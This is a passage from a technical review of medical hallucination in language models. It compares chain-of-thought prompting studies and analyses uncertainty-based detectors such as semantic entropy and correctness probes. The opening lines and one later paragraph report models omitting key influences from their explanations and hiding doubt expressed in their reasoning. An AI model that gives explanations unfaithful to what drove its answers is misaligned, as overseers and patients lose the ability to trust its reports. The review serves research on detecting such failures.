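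Five physicians also checked the same three models' replies to 30 patient questions from Reddit for hallucinated facts. They flagged one in 450 ratings. Those questions contained no planted hints, so the result doesn't cover the models' justifications for wrong answers. But it suggests that a model can omit important influences from its explanations and still give replies in which physicians find almost nothing false.

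## Whether step-by-step reasoning lowers or raises hallucination

A written chain of reasoning can change a model's answer even if it doesn't show what produced that answer. Two large studies from 2025 compared step-by-step reasoning about medicine with ordinary prompting. With step-by-step reasoning, hallucinations were less common in one study, but most models scored lower in the other.

### Fewer hallucinations on Med-HALT

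Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who wrote mARC-QA.) Asking for a chain of thought reduced hallucination in 86.4% of their comparisons. It raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model from 2025, from 87.6% to over 97%, eliminating more than three-quarters of its failures.

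An earlier version of the paper describes the method. The questions came from Med-HALT, a test with three reasoning tasks and four memory tasks. In the reasoning tasks, the model has to judge an answer that the question presents as correct, notice that none of the options is right, or recognise that a question is nonsense. In the memory tasks, it has to match papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to their titles, links or ID numbers. The researchers asked each question first as written, then with "Let's think step by step" added.

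The design is strong because the model and the question stay the same and only one sentence changes. The tasks also suit the purpose, since most of them test whether a model will assert something false. But a count of comparisons doesn't show how large the typical improvement was. The 86.4% also can't come from one comparison per model and task, because that would make 77 comparisons, of which 66 successes would be 85.7% and 67 would be 87.0%.

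The earlier version's scoring is less satisfactory. A correct answer earned one point and an incorrect one lost a quarter of a point, so a model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly averages *p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or 1.25*p* − 0.25. This "hallucination" score therefore ranks models exactly as accuracy would. That hardly matters in the memory tasks, where a wrong title is an invented citation. In the reasoning tasks, though, a wrong choice may be an ordinary error, and the score does not count false claims in the model's reasoning steps.

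### Lower scores on clinical records

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from a much larger set of models. The study tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patients' records, case reports and online consultations. The models had to classify diagnoses, extract details, assign codes, answer questions or write summaries. With one prompt, they had to return only the answer, and with the other, they had to reason step by step first.

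With the second prompt, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. Some weaker models lost more than eight points. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The researchers also wrote four versions of each pair of prompts and tested them on four models. Scores fell every time, so the result doesn't depend on one particular wording.

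These scores average several measures: accuracy for classification, a combination of precision and recall for extraction, and word overlap with a reference text for summaries and written answers. A model can score lower on such tasks without reasoning badly, for instance if it puts its answer inside an explanation that the scoring program can't parse. Wu and colleagues restricted one of their analyses to models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time with the reasoning prompt, which suggests that others did not.

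Wu and colleagues also checked four models' reasoning chains for hallucinations, on tasks that involved predicting deaths and diagnosing disease from hospital records. Their judge model, OpenAI's o3, found hallucinations in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains, 23.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's, 25.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 27.5% of those from Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model. A clinician who reviewed a sample of 200 agreed with 97.2% of o3's hallucination labels, but this doesn't measure how many hallucinations o3 missed. The direct answers have no equivalent rate because they contain no reasoning to check. The study shows that chains lower scores and that many contain false or unsupported claims, but it doesn't show that they make the final answers more hallucinated.

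Step-by-step reasoning can also lower accuracy on exam questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that asking MedGemma to reason step by step turned 750 correct answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right. The net loss was 238 correct answers, or 5.7% of the 4,183 questions, but 30% of the answers switched between right and wrong. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poisoning and the right antidote, atropine, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. The small open models that Xu and colleagues tested also tended to do slightly worse with step-by-step reasoning.

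### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

All these experiments changed the prompt, but developers can also train a model to reason. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, which has the model make many attempts and strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The trained model then writes a long chain of reasoning whether or not the user asks for one. When Wu and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to return only the answer, it would normally still have reasoned first, so its two scores aren't a comparison of reasoning with no reasoning.

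Their appendix contains a better comparison, which covers six Qwen3 models, released by Alibaba in 2025, each with its built-in thinking mode on and off. Seven of the 24 scores below are estimates, accurate to about 0.1 points, based on the published differences and confidence intervals.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, direct prompt | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, direct prompt | Thinking on, step-by-step prompt |
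|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 33.3 | 33.2 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the direct prompt, thinking mode, which uses trained reasoning, raised all six scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. On the same clinical tasks, the step-by-step prompt lowered 11 of 12 scores. The study's title is therefore too broad, because trained reasoning helped. One possible reason for the difference is that thinking mode keeps the reasoning separate from the reply, so the reply can still follow the required format.

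These scores measure task accuracy, however, and models trained to reason reportedly do worse on questions that depend on recalling a fact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research published up to June 2025. It describes several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on short factual questions, including those in the tests SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Reasoning models were also worse at declining questions that have no answer.

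The way developers train these models may be responsible, because rewarding only correct final answers encourages guessing, much as exam scoring does. One group in the survey changed the reward to encourage "I don't know" on unanswerable questions, which reduced hallucinations on those questions without hurting performance on the others. Another found that training with only reinforcement learning or only imitation of worked examples led to severe hallucination, whereas combining the two improved performance on factual questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes that researchers disagree on whether this applies to models that have completed every stage of training.

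Many of these comparisons involve models that differ in more than reasoning. Turning thinking on and off in a single model can give a different result, even on the same test. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), the 1.7B version of Qwen3 answered TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. Thinking corrected 12.3% of the answers and turned 5.4% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 24.7% to 31.6%. The paper calls the newly wrong answers "thinking-induced hallucination", a fair description of those answers that would be misleading if applied to the thinking mode as a whole.

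In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on a possible trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. None established, under matched conditions, that a particular intervention had both improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable on facts. Reasoning models do hallucinate, but it is not established that better reasoning is the cause.

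### Evidence from 2026

Evidence on reasoning models from 2026 comes mostly from outside medicine. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models were more likely than others to abstain when asked whether a thing existed, but they hallucinated much more when the question assumed it did. GPT-5 may have behaved similarly with fabricated medical details, since a warning prompt removed most of its failures.

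Reasoning seems to make some models more likely to abstain and others less. On unanswerable questions about videos in *TRAPSBench* (2026), thinking made one model more likely to abstain, by 4 to 13 percentage points, and a Qwen model less likely. The Qwen model expressed doubt in 24% of the reasoning chains that ended in a made-up answer, but left that doubt out of the answer.

The earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper includes a small medical comparison, in which physicians checked what five models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had hallucination rates of 0–0.25% across three tasks, against 18.7–24.6% for GPT-4o. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained to reason at length, did about as well as o1, at 0–0.5%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a possible discrepancy in their figures for one of the Gemini models, and all five models are now old.

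A better medical test would compare a current model's replies to the same clinical questions with thinking on and off, counting false claims as well as wrong answers. The MedGemma study compared two prompts on exam questions, so it can't replace this test.

### Chain length

A common explanation for the harm is that in a long chain of reasoning, an early mistake can spread through everything that follows. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* concludes that step-by-step answers carry early false premises forward and contain more logical errors. Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting four models' responses into ten groups by chain length. As chains got longer, the loss relative to direct answers grew from about 5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to 22% for Me-LLaMA-70B.

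Each group compared the two prompts on the same items, so longer chains can't look worse just because they accompany harder questions. But the researchers didn't control the length of the chains. A record full of contradictory notes might both lead a model to write a long chain and be poorly suited to step-by-step reasoning, in which case forcing the model to be brief might not help. The MedGemma study's evidence is weaker still. It reports that 90.7% of the harmful chains exceeded 500 characters, but 500 characters is only about 80 words, and the figure is uninformative unless chains that led to correct answers were shorter.

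Setting the amount of reasoning directly is a better test, and in these tests longer reasoning looks much less harmful. *HalluWorld* (2026) measures hallucination against simulated worlds in which the researchers know every fact. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% with reasoning disabled, 5.0% at low and medium settings, and 4.8% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. On questions about cause and effect, Claude's rate rose more sharply, from 19.7% to 27.1% at the maximum setting, while GPT-5.5's stayed within 1.4 points of its starting value. In *PhantomBench*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at a medium reasoning level than at a low one.

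### Tasks, model strength and the choice of measure

Model strength explains some of the disagreement between the two large studies. Wu and colleagues report that stronger models lost less, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.973) when they grouped models by ability. Individual models fit this trend much less closely. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was in the strongest group but lost 6.6 points, while the small Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both strong reasoning models, yet the step-by-step prompt improved Pro's score on Med-HALT and lowered Flash's score on clinical records.

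The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. On Med-HALT, step-by-step reasoning may help a model detect that a suggested answer is wrong. Extracting every drug and dose from a record requires little deduction, and a chain that restates the record adds another opportunity to omit or distort a detail. Two of Wu and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Numbers, units and abbreviations were more common in chains that led to wrong answers, and the loss was smaller when the medical concepts in the chain matched those in the record.

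The baselines also differed. Wu and colleagues told models to give only the answer, whereas the direct questions in Kim and colleagues' earlier version came with no instructions, so models could also explain their answers. The benefit on Med-HALT may therefore come from making reasoning more deliberate rather than from adding reasoning where there was none.

The choice of measure matters just as much, because a chain of reasoning can improve the answer and add false claims at the same time. If 3% of a model's claims were false, independently of one another, a five-claim explanation would have a 14% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a 20-claim chain would have a 46% chance. *HalluHard* (2026), which includes questions about legal cases, reports that models with stronger reasoning wrote longer replies with more claims and references, which created more opportunities to hallucinate.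 Counting false claims as a share of all claims removes the effect of length, but a patient who reads the whole reply still sees every false claim.

Even the hallucination rate per claim can change independently of performance. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) followed one chemistry model through its training. At the start, 34.7% of the claims in its chains of thought were fabricated. Training on worked examples reduced this to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer left it at 22.6%. Adding a reward for accurate claims lowered it to 4.3%, although task performance had already levelled off. A medical model's exam score could likewise improve without any improvement in the reasoning that a clinician reads.

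### Are most hallucinations reasoning failures?

Kim and colleagues also report that physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning. If that is right, developers should put more effort into improving how models reason and less into giving them more medical knowledge. But the figure depends on physicians inferring from a faulty text why the model wrote it.

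The choice of tasks may have contributed. In the earlier version, seven annotators with medical training reviewed the models' replies about the 20 hospital cases. One of the models' three tasks was to put the events of a case in order, and mistakes on that task will usually concern time, whatever caused them. The annotators also often disagreed about the type of hallucination, with an average agreement of 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one timeline by GPT-4o, the first annotator objected to a missing stomach operation, the second to the treatment of two earlier visits, and the third to findings placed at the wrong time.

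A gap in knowledge can also look like a failure of reasoning. Co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic, can cause liver injury that begins weeks after the last dose. A model without this information might rule the drug out as the cause because the patient had already stopped taking it. A physician could reasonably label this a temporal reasoning failure, even though the deduction is sound and the error comes from the missing fact.

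Even a real mistake in a model's reasoning may not have caused its answer. In experiments that edited the reasoning, models sometimes gave the same answer after it was damaged, so a model could reach a diagnosis some other way and then write a faulty justification. The rate of a mistake in hallucinated answers means little unless it is compared with the rate in sound ones. If 70% of hallucinated answers had a temporal error in their reasoning, but so did 65% of sound ones, the error would explain very little.

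Researchers could test whether a faulty step causes a hallucination by correcting only that step, letting the model continue, and checking whether the hallucination disappears. They would need to rewrite a harmless step in other chains as a control, since any interruption might change the answer. The MedGemma study provides a partial test of causation by comparing each answer with the one the model gave without a chain. The comparison is good evidence that asking for reasoning led to the neostigmine answer, but it doesn't show which step was responsible, or whether writing 80 words about something else would have had the same effect.

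## Detection from uncertainty and disagreement between samples

A detector can catch hallucinations even if nobody knows what caused them. The simplest detectors look for signs that a model is uncertain, using the probabilities it assigns to its words, its stated confidence, or differences between its answers when it is asked the same question several times. These detectors don't check medical evidence, so they work on questions whose answers nobody has looked up. But they can't catch a false answer that the model gives with as much certainty as a true one.

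Researchers usually test these detectors on exam questions, so most published figures measure how well the detectors find errors of any kind, not only hallucinations.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A token-probability score combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, for example by averaging their negative logarithms, so that improbable wording produces a high score. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities, but some companies don't release these probabilities to users.

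These probabilities apply to wordings, so the probability of a single meaning can be split among several of them. Suppose someone asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the model gives "acetazolamide" a probability of 0.3 and "Diamox", a brand name for the same drug, a probability of 0.2. Neither wording is very probable, but the model would name the drug half the time. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

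Stated confidence is easier to obtain, because the user only has to ask the model for a number. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for their confidence in their answers to 500 MedMCQA questions. The last column of the table gives the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly while stating confidence above 80%.

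| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

GPT-5 was the only model that was not overconfident on average. A rule that accepted only answers with confidence above 80% would have caught about two of Mistral-7B's 251 errors and about 69 of GPT-5's 86. But because GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%, the rule would probably have rejected many of its correct answers too.

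Signs of uncertainty don't always agree. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them in Qwen2.5-14B on non-medical classification tasks. Stated confidence rose with token probability in 15 of 16 settings, but it was less closely related to entropy, a measure of spread, and often rose with entropy when it should have fallen.

### Comparing repeated answers

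In 2023, Manakul and colleagues introduced SelfCheckGPT, which samples several responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original response against them. If the original gives 1987 as the year a drug reached the market, and the samples give 1979, 1992 and 2001, the sentence gets a high score, indicating that it is more likely to be hallucinated. The method needs only the text of the responses, so it works on closed models.

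SelfCheckGPT assumes that when a model answers the same question several times, true answers will agree and hallucinated ones will vary. This is plausible for facts such as dates. A model that has learned a date will usually repeat it, whereas one that hasn't will guess, and its guesses will tend to differ because there are many possible wrong dates.

Comparing free-text answers raises the Diamox problem again, because two answers can differ in every word and agree completely. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed it with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to detecting hallucinations. It has three steps:

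1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten or more, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the share *p* of the answers in each group, and then the entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where Σ means adding up the result for all groups.

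Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other, because a specific answer also entails a vaguer one. For example, "take acetazolamide twice a day" entails "take acetazolamide", but not the reverse. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can group the answers by letter instead. The original version of semantic entropy weighted answers by their token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy counts them instead, so it also works on closed models.

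Suppose ten answers to the mountain sickness question divide as follows.

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetazolamide | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Dexamethasone | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Nifedipine | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The minimum is 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, and the maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30, when every answer has a different meaning. If two of the five acetazolamide answers said "Diamox" and the method compared words instead of meanings, the split would be 3/2/3/2 and the entropy would rise to 1.37, even though the answers would not disagree any more about treatment.

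### When hallucinated answers agree

Suppose a user asks about Neurostatin, the invented drug in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, and all ten answers advise the patient to keep taking it. The answers form one group, so *p* = 1 and *H* = −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers that agreed would also score 0, so any filter based on *H* that accepts them will also accept the false ones.

If the model added its own details and recommended a different dose of Neurostatin in each of the ten answers, the answers would differ in meaning and have high entropy. Semantic entropy should therefore be better at catching facts that a model makes up than falsehoods that the user supplied. Omar and colleagues' tests at zero temperature suggest that repeated acceptance of a user's falsehood is a realistic problem. Some detectors, such as *Inv-Entropy* (2025), also reword the question before sampling, but the reworded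 question still contains the falsehood.

Falsehoods learned from the training data can produce the same agreement. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five answers per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for incorrect answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Incorrect answers had higher entropy, as expected, but the difference was too small to be useful (AUROC 0.58). A widely repeated health myth could produce equally consistent answers.

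Treating disagreement as a sign of hallucination can also fail, because sound answers sometimes disagree. If a question doesn't mention that the patient has diabetes, one answer might suit a diabetic patient and another a patient without the disease. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) rewrites clear medical questions in this way to study uncertainty that comes from the question. Several treatments may also be equally good. In these cases, high entropy indicates that the user should supply more information or that doctors have a choice, and it would be a mistake to reject the answers as hallucinations.

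### Ten models and eleven specialties

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used 1,810 medical exam questions to compare semantic entropy with methods that need less computation. They tested ten open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions cover eleven specialties. Six are common, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and the other five include occupational therapy and biomedical engineering. The questions fall into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other.

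The models wrote out an answer and ended with the letter of the option they chose. For semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by letter. They shuffled the options each time, so a model that tended to choose the first option would give different answers across samples. The methods that needed less computation were two token-probability scores and a prompt asking the model to reread its answer and rate its certainty.

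Semantic entropy performed best overall, both at separating right answers from wrong ones and at calibration. It worked reasonably well on nearly all the models, whereas stated confidence was more reliable in larger models. Neither medical training nor training in reasoning consistently improved the uncertainty estimates. The paper presents most of its AUROC values only in charts, but *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) gives exact values for 2,364 MedQA questions. On those questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.90 across nine models, and 0.80 for GPT-5.1.

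Llama-3.2-3B was the weakest model, answering only about half of the obstetrics questions correctly, but it had the highest AUROC, meaning its entropy best separated right answers from wrong ones. This is likely because a weak model gets many questions wrong by guessing, and guesses vary. A strong model answers those questions correctly, so more of its remaining errors are consistent. Comparing AUROCs between models is therefore unfair to the stronger ones. It can also mislead a buyer, since Llama-3.2-3B's high AUROC doesn't make up for getting about half the questions wrong, and its calibration was among the worst.

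A more accurate model could also be less well calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 89% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated.

Within a given model, entropy was less informative on harder types of question, and questions about procedures were the hardest. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, had the highest accuracy on procedure questions (71.5%), but its entropy was less reliable on them than on any other type. A hospital that tested a detector mostly on definitions, the easiest type, would overestimate how well it worked on procedures.

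All ten models scored between 27% and 35% on speech-language pathology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although DeepSeek-R1 scored 93% on clinical psychology. Such a large gap may mean that the questions or the answer key are faulty. If the key is wrong, a detector that accepts a correct answer will appear to have missed an error. The chart of uncertainty by specialty omits speech-language pathology and covers the other ten specialties.

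### Cheaper estimates from reasoning traces

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, so Testoni and Calixto tried to estimate uncertainty from a single answer by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. The reasoning these models produce includes self-directed questions, and often the word "Wait" where a step is reconsidered. The researchers counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a linear model to predict from these counts whether the answer is right. They fitted it on 40% of the questions put to the reasoning models and tested it on the rest.

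This estimate outperformed the token-probability scores and came close to semantic entropy. It can work even if the reasoning is not faithful, because it uses only the amount of hesitation, not the medical content, and the model may still write more when a question is hard.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because it learned from hundreds of questions with known answers, while semantic entropy needs none. The new method may also be fragile, since training the next version of a model to reason more briefly would change all three counts and require refitting the linear model.

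Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of a score. They sampled 20 answers per question and aimed for sets that contained the correct option 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's sets averaged 1.18 options and contained the correct one 93.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's sets were smaller, averaging 1.08 options, but contained the correct one only 85.5% of the time, below the 90% target.

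### Confidently wrong models and strict safety limits

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still give some hallucinated answers such low entropy that no cut-off will remove them. For example, a detector might be tested on 800 sound answers and 200 hallucinated ones. The entropy is 0 for 600 of the sound answers and 50 of the hallucinated ones, and the other 150 hallucinated answers have a higher entropy than every sound answer. The AUROC is 0.84, but even the strictest filter, which releases only answers with an entropy of 0, would release 650 answers, of which 50 (7.7%) are hallucinated. A hospital that accepted at most 5% could not use this detector.

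*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers alike had an entropy of 0, so entropy could not tell them apart. Phillips and colleagues call these errors "confidently wrong". They occurred even though entropy's overall AUROC was 0.844. Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree.

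One remedy is a correctness probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. It was trained on questions whose answers had already been marked right or wrong. On TriviaQA, the probe gave different scores to many of the Qwen answers with zero entropy, and combining its scores with entropy raised the AUROC to 0.910.

The probe was much less helpful in medicine. The table shows AUROCs for MedicalQA, which contains questions from MedQA and MedMCQA without their answer options. All four models are small and date from 2024 or 2025.

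| Model | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.3% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.3% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.3% | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

On MedicalQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC for two models and lowered it for two, and the average fell slightly, from 0.702 to 0.691. The average also fell on BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, from 0.760 to 0.744. Phillips and colleagues describe the gains from combining the signals as consistent across all three datasets, though they acknowledge MedicalQA as an exception. For semantic entropy, the average rose only on TriviaQA. The probe did improve the much weaker token-probability score on both medical datasets. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences may be due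 to chance.

Phillips and colleagues make a stronger case for changing how researchers judge detectors. They propose setting a limit on the share of released answers that may be wrong, choosing the detector's cut-off on one set of questions, and measuring the actual share on another. They tried limits from 5% to 30% and averaged the gap between the limit and the measured share. With Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe reduced the average gap from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points for the token-probability score, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 for semantic entropy.

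On MedicalQA, the average gap for semantic entropy was 41 points, but a large gap can also mean that a detector released no answers. When a detector rejects every question, there are no released answers to measure, so the researchers use the model's overall error rate instead. Gemma was wrong on 82.7% of the questions and the average limit was 17.5%, so a detector that released nothing would have a gap of about 65.2 points. Six of the seven detectors tested on Gemma had a gap of 65.7 points, so they probably released nothing at any limit. Such a detector would be useless to a doctor but would not expose anyone to a false answer, so it would be clearer to report its results separately from those of filters that release too many false answers.

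### The cost of abstaining in radiology

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) put 706 questions about scans and other medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They sampled 15 answers to each question and had the same model group them by meaning. They then rejected questions whose entropy exceeded a threshold and recalculated accuracy on the rest.

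With the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the filter kept only 334 of the 706 questions. It removed about 262 wrong answers and 110 correct ones. About 79 wrong answers remained, so almost a quarter of the answers a radiologist would have seen were wrong. For GPT-4.1, the filter kept 499 questions. The paper gives an accuracy of 63.8% on these, but its results for the separate datasets and its stated gain of 13.5 points both imply 68.3%.

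Much of GPT-4o's gain came from dropping the hardest kinds of question. The first four rows of the table come from a public benchmark, and the last comes from a hospital collection in which the model had to give a diagnosis.

| Question about | Questions | Accuracy on all | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 125 | 81.6% | 114 | 84.2% |
| Plane of the image | 125 | 71.2% | 105 | 79.0% |
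| Organ | 125 | 69.6% | 75 | 77.3% |
| Abnormality | 125 | 13.6% | 11 | 36.4% |
| Diagnosis | 206 | 34.0% | 29 | 48.3% |

If the filter had kept the same number of questions in each row but chosen them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. So roughly 18 of the 25 points came from changing the mix of questions, and only about 7 from picking the better answers within each kind. Refusing every question about an abnormality or a diagnosis would have left 375 questions with an accuracy of 74.1%, without any repeated sampling. The filter kept only 40 of the 331 questions about abnormalities and diagnoses, which are what a doctor most needs from a scan.

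The thresholds were also more lenient than they might appear. Wienholt and colleagues calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms and set the stricter threshold at 0.3. If nine of the 15 answers named one disease and six named another, the entropy would be 0.29, and the question would pass even this threshold. A question would pass the looser threshold, 0.6, if its answers were split 4/4/4/3 between four diseases. GPT-4.1's answers varied less than GPT-4o's, so the same threshold rejected far fewer questions for GPT-4.1. Each model would therefore need its own threshold.

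Each question cost about $0.72, including $0.61 for comparing the answers with one another, and the researchers consider this affordable. The whole procedure took about six seconds with all the requests running in parallel. The researchers acknowledge that a model can repeat the same false answer with high confidence. In one of their examples, GPT-4o consistently misidentified a scan as an MRI without contrast.

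### Uncertainty on altered medical questions

At least three studies from 2026 measured uncertainty on altered medical questions. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to MedQA questions where they considered this information irrelevant to the diagnosis. They used semantic entropy to measure how this affected nine models' confidence.

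Stating that the patient was homosexual lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and GPT-5.1's by 1.4. Stating that the patient was heterosexual lowered them by 2.7 and 0.8 points, so part of the effect may come from adding any statement of sexual orientation. Adding "homosexual" changed semantic entropy's AUROC by between −0.03 and +0.01, so it ranked the answers almost as well as before, although Testoni and Calixto describe the results as a "calibration crisis".

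A rough calculation suggests that entropy rose on many of the new errors. These made up about a quarter of OpenBioLLM-70B's errors after the edit. If their entropy had been no higher than that of sound answers, the AUROC would have fallen from 0.90 to about 0.80, but it fell only to 0.87. In one exception, a free-text example, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV when the sentence was present. Nothing in the case supported HIV, and the model's confidence remained high.

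The paper converts entropy into confidence by dividing it by its maximum for four options, ln 4, and subtracting the result from 1, which makes its calibration figures harder to interpret. Confidence is 77% when nine of ten answers agree, and only 26% when the answers split 5/3/2. A model whose most common answer was right exactly as often as it appeared would look badly calibrated on this scale.

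Tahermazandarani and colleagues altered their MedMCQA questions in two ways. They first added warnings that the information might be incomplete, which hardly changed the models' stated confidence. The warnings removed no information, and accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of its original value, but they treat the steady confidence as a failure. GPT-5 was already well calibrated, so its confidence did not need to fall.

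Tahermazandarani and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose it only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while Llama 3's rose from 91% to 97%. This option is a poor replacement, because a case that clearly points to acetazolamide still contains enough information to identify the drug when it isn't listed. A model could reasonably reject the option as false, but the other options were also wrong, so high confidence in any of them was unjustified. The paper doesn't report how well confidence separated the models' right and wrong choices on these questions.

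Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, used a fairer replacement, "None of the options is correct". They tested eight uncertainty methods and 12 models on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the original questions, the models answered only 34% to 47% correctly, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.66. For 11 of the 12 models, the probability of the chosen letter, which requires only one answer from the model, was among the best methods for separating correct answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, every method worked best on MRI scans, where the model was right 69% of the time, and poorly on microscope slides of tissue, where it was right 32% of the time.

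When the researchers replaced the correct option, accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, but average uncertainty rarely rose and sometimes fell. A filter that had worked on the original questions would therefore have missed many more errors. The researchers also added "None of the options is correct" while keeping the correct option, a test similar to the control missing from Bedi and colleagues' text-only experiment. Accuracy then fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the phrase itself did not distract these models much, though they may still have been biased against choosing it when it was right.

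Uncertainty on the original question partly predicted which correct answers would become wrong after the options were edited. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the probability of the chosen letter predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.80 when a new option was added and 0.65 when it replaced the correct option. Fazla and colleagues present this as evidence that uncertainty can identify fragile answers. However, they took the most common of ten sampled answers as the model's choice. If those answers split 5/4/1, another ten could easily have a different most common answer, so sampling alone may have caused some of the flips.

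None of the three studies planted a false medical claim, so they don't show how often semantic entropy misses one. Researchers could measure this by sampling ten replies to each of Omar and colleagues' cases and having physicians mark which replies accept the fabrication. They would then compare the entropy of cases where nearly all replies accept the fabrication with that of cases where nearly all reject it. If the two were similar, semantic entropy would not help detect the falsehoods that a model accepts most consistently.

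## Detection by altering the question and watching the answer

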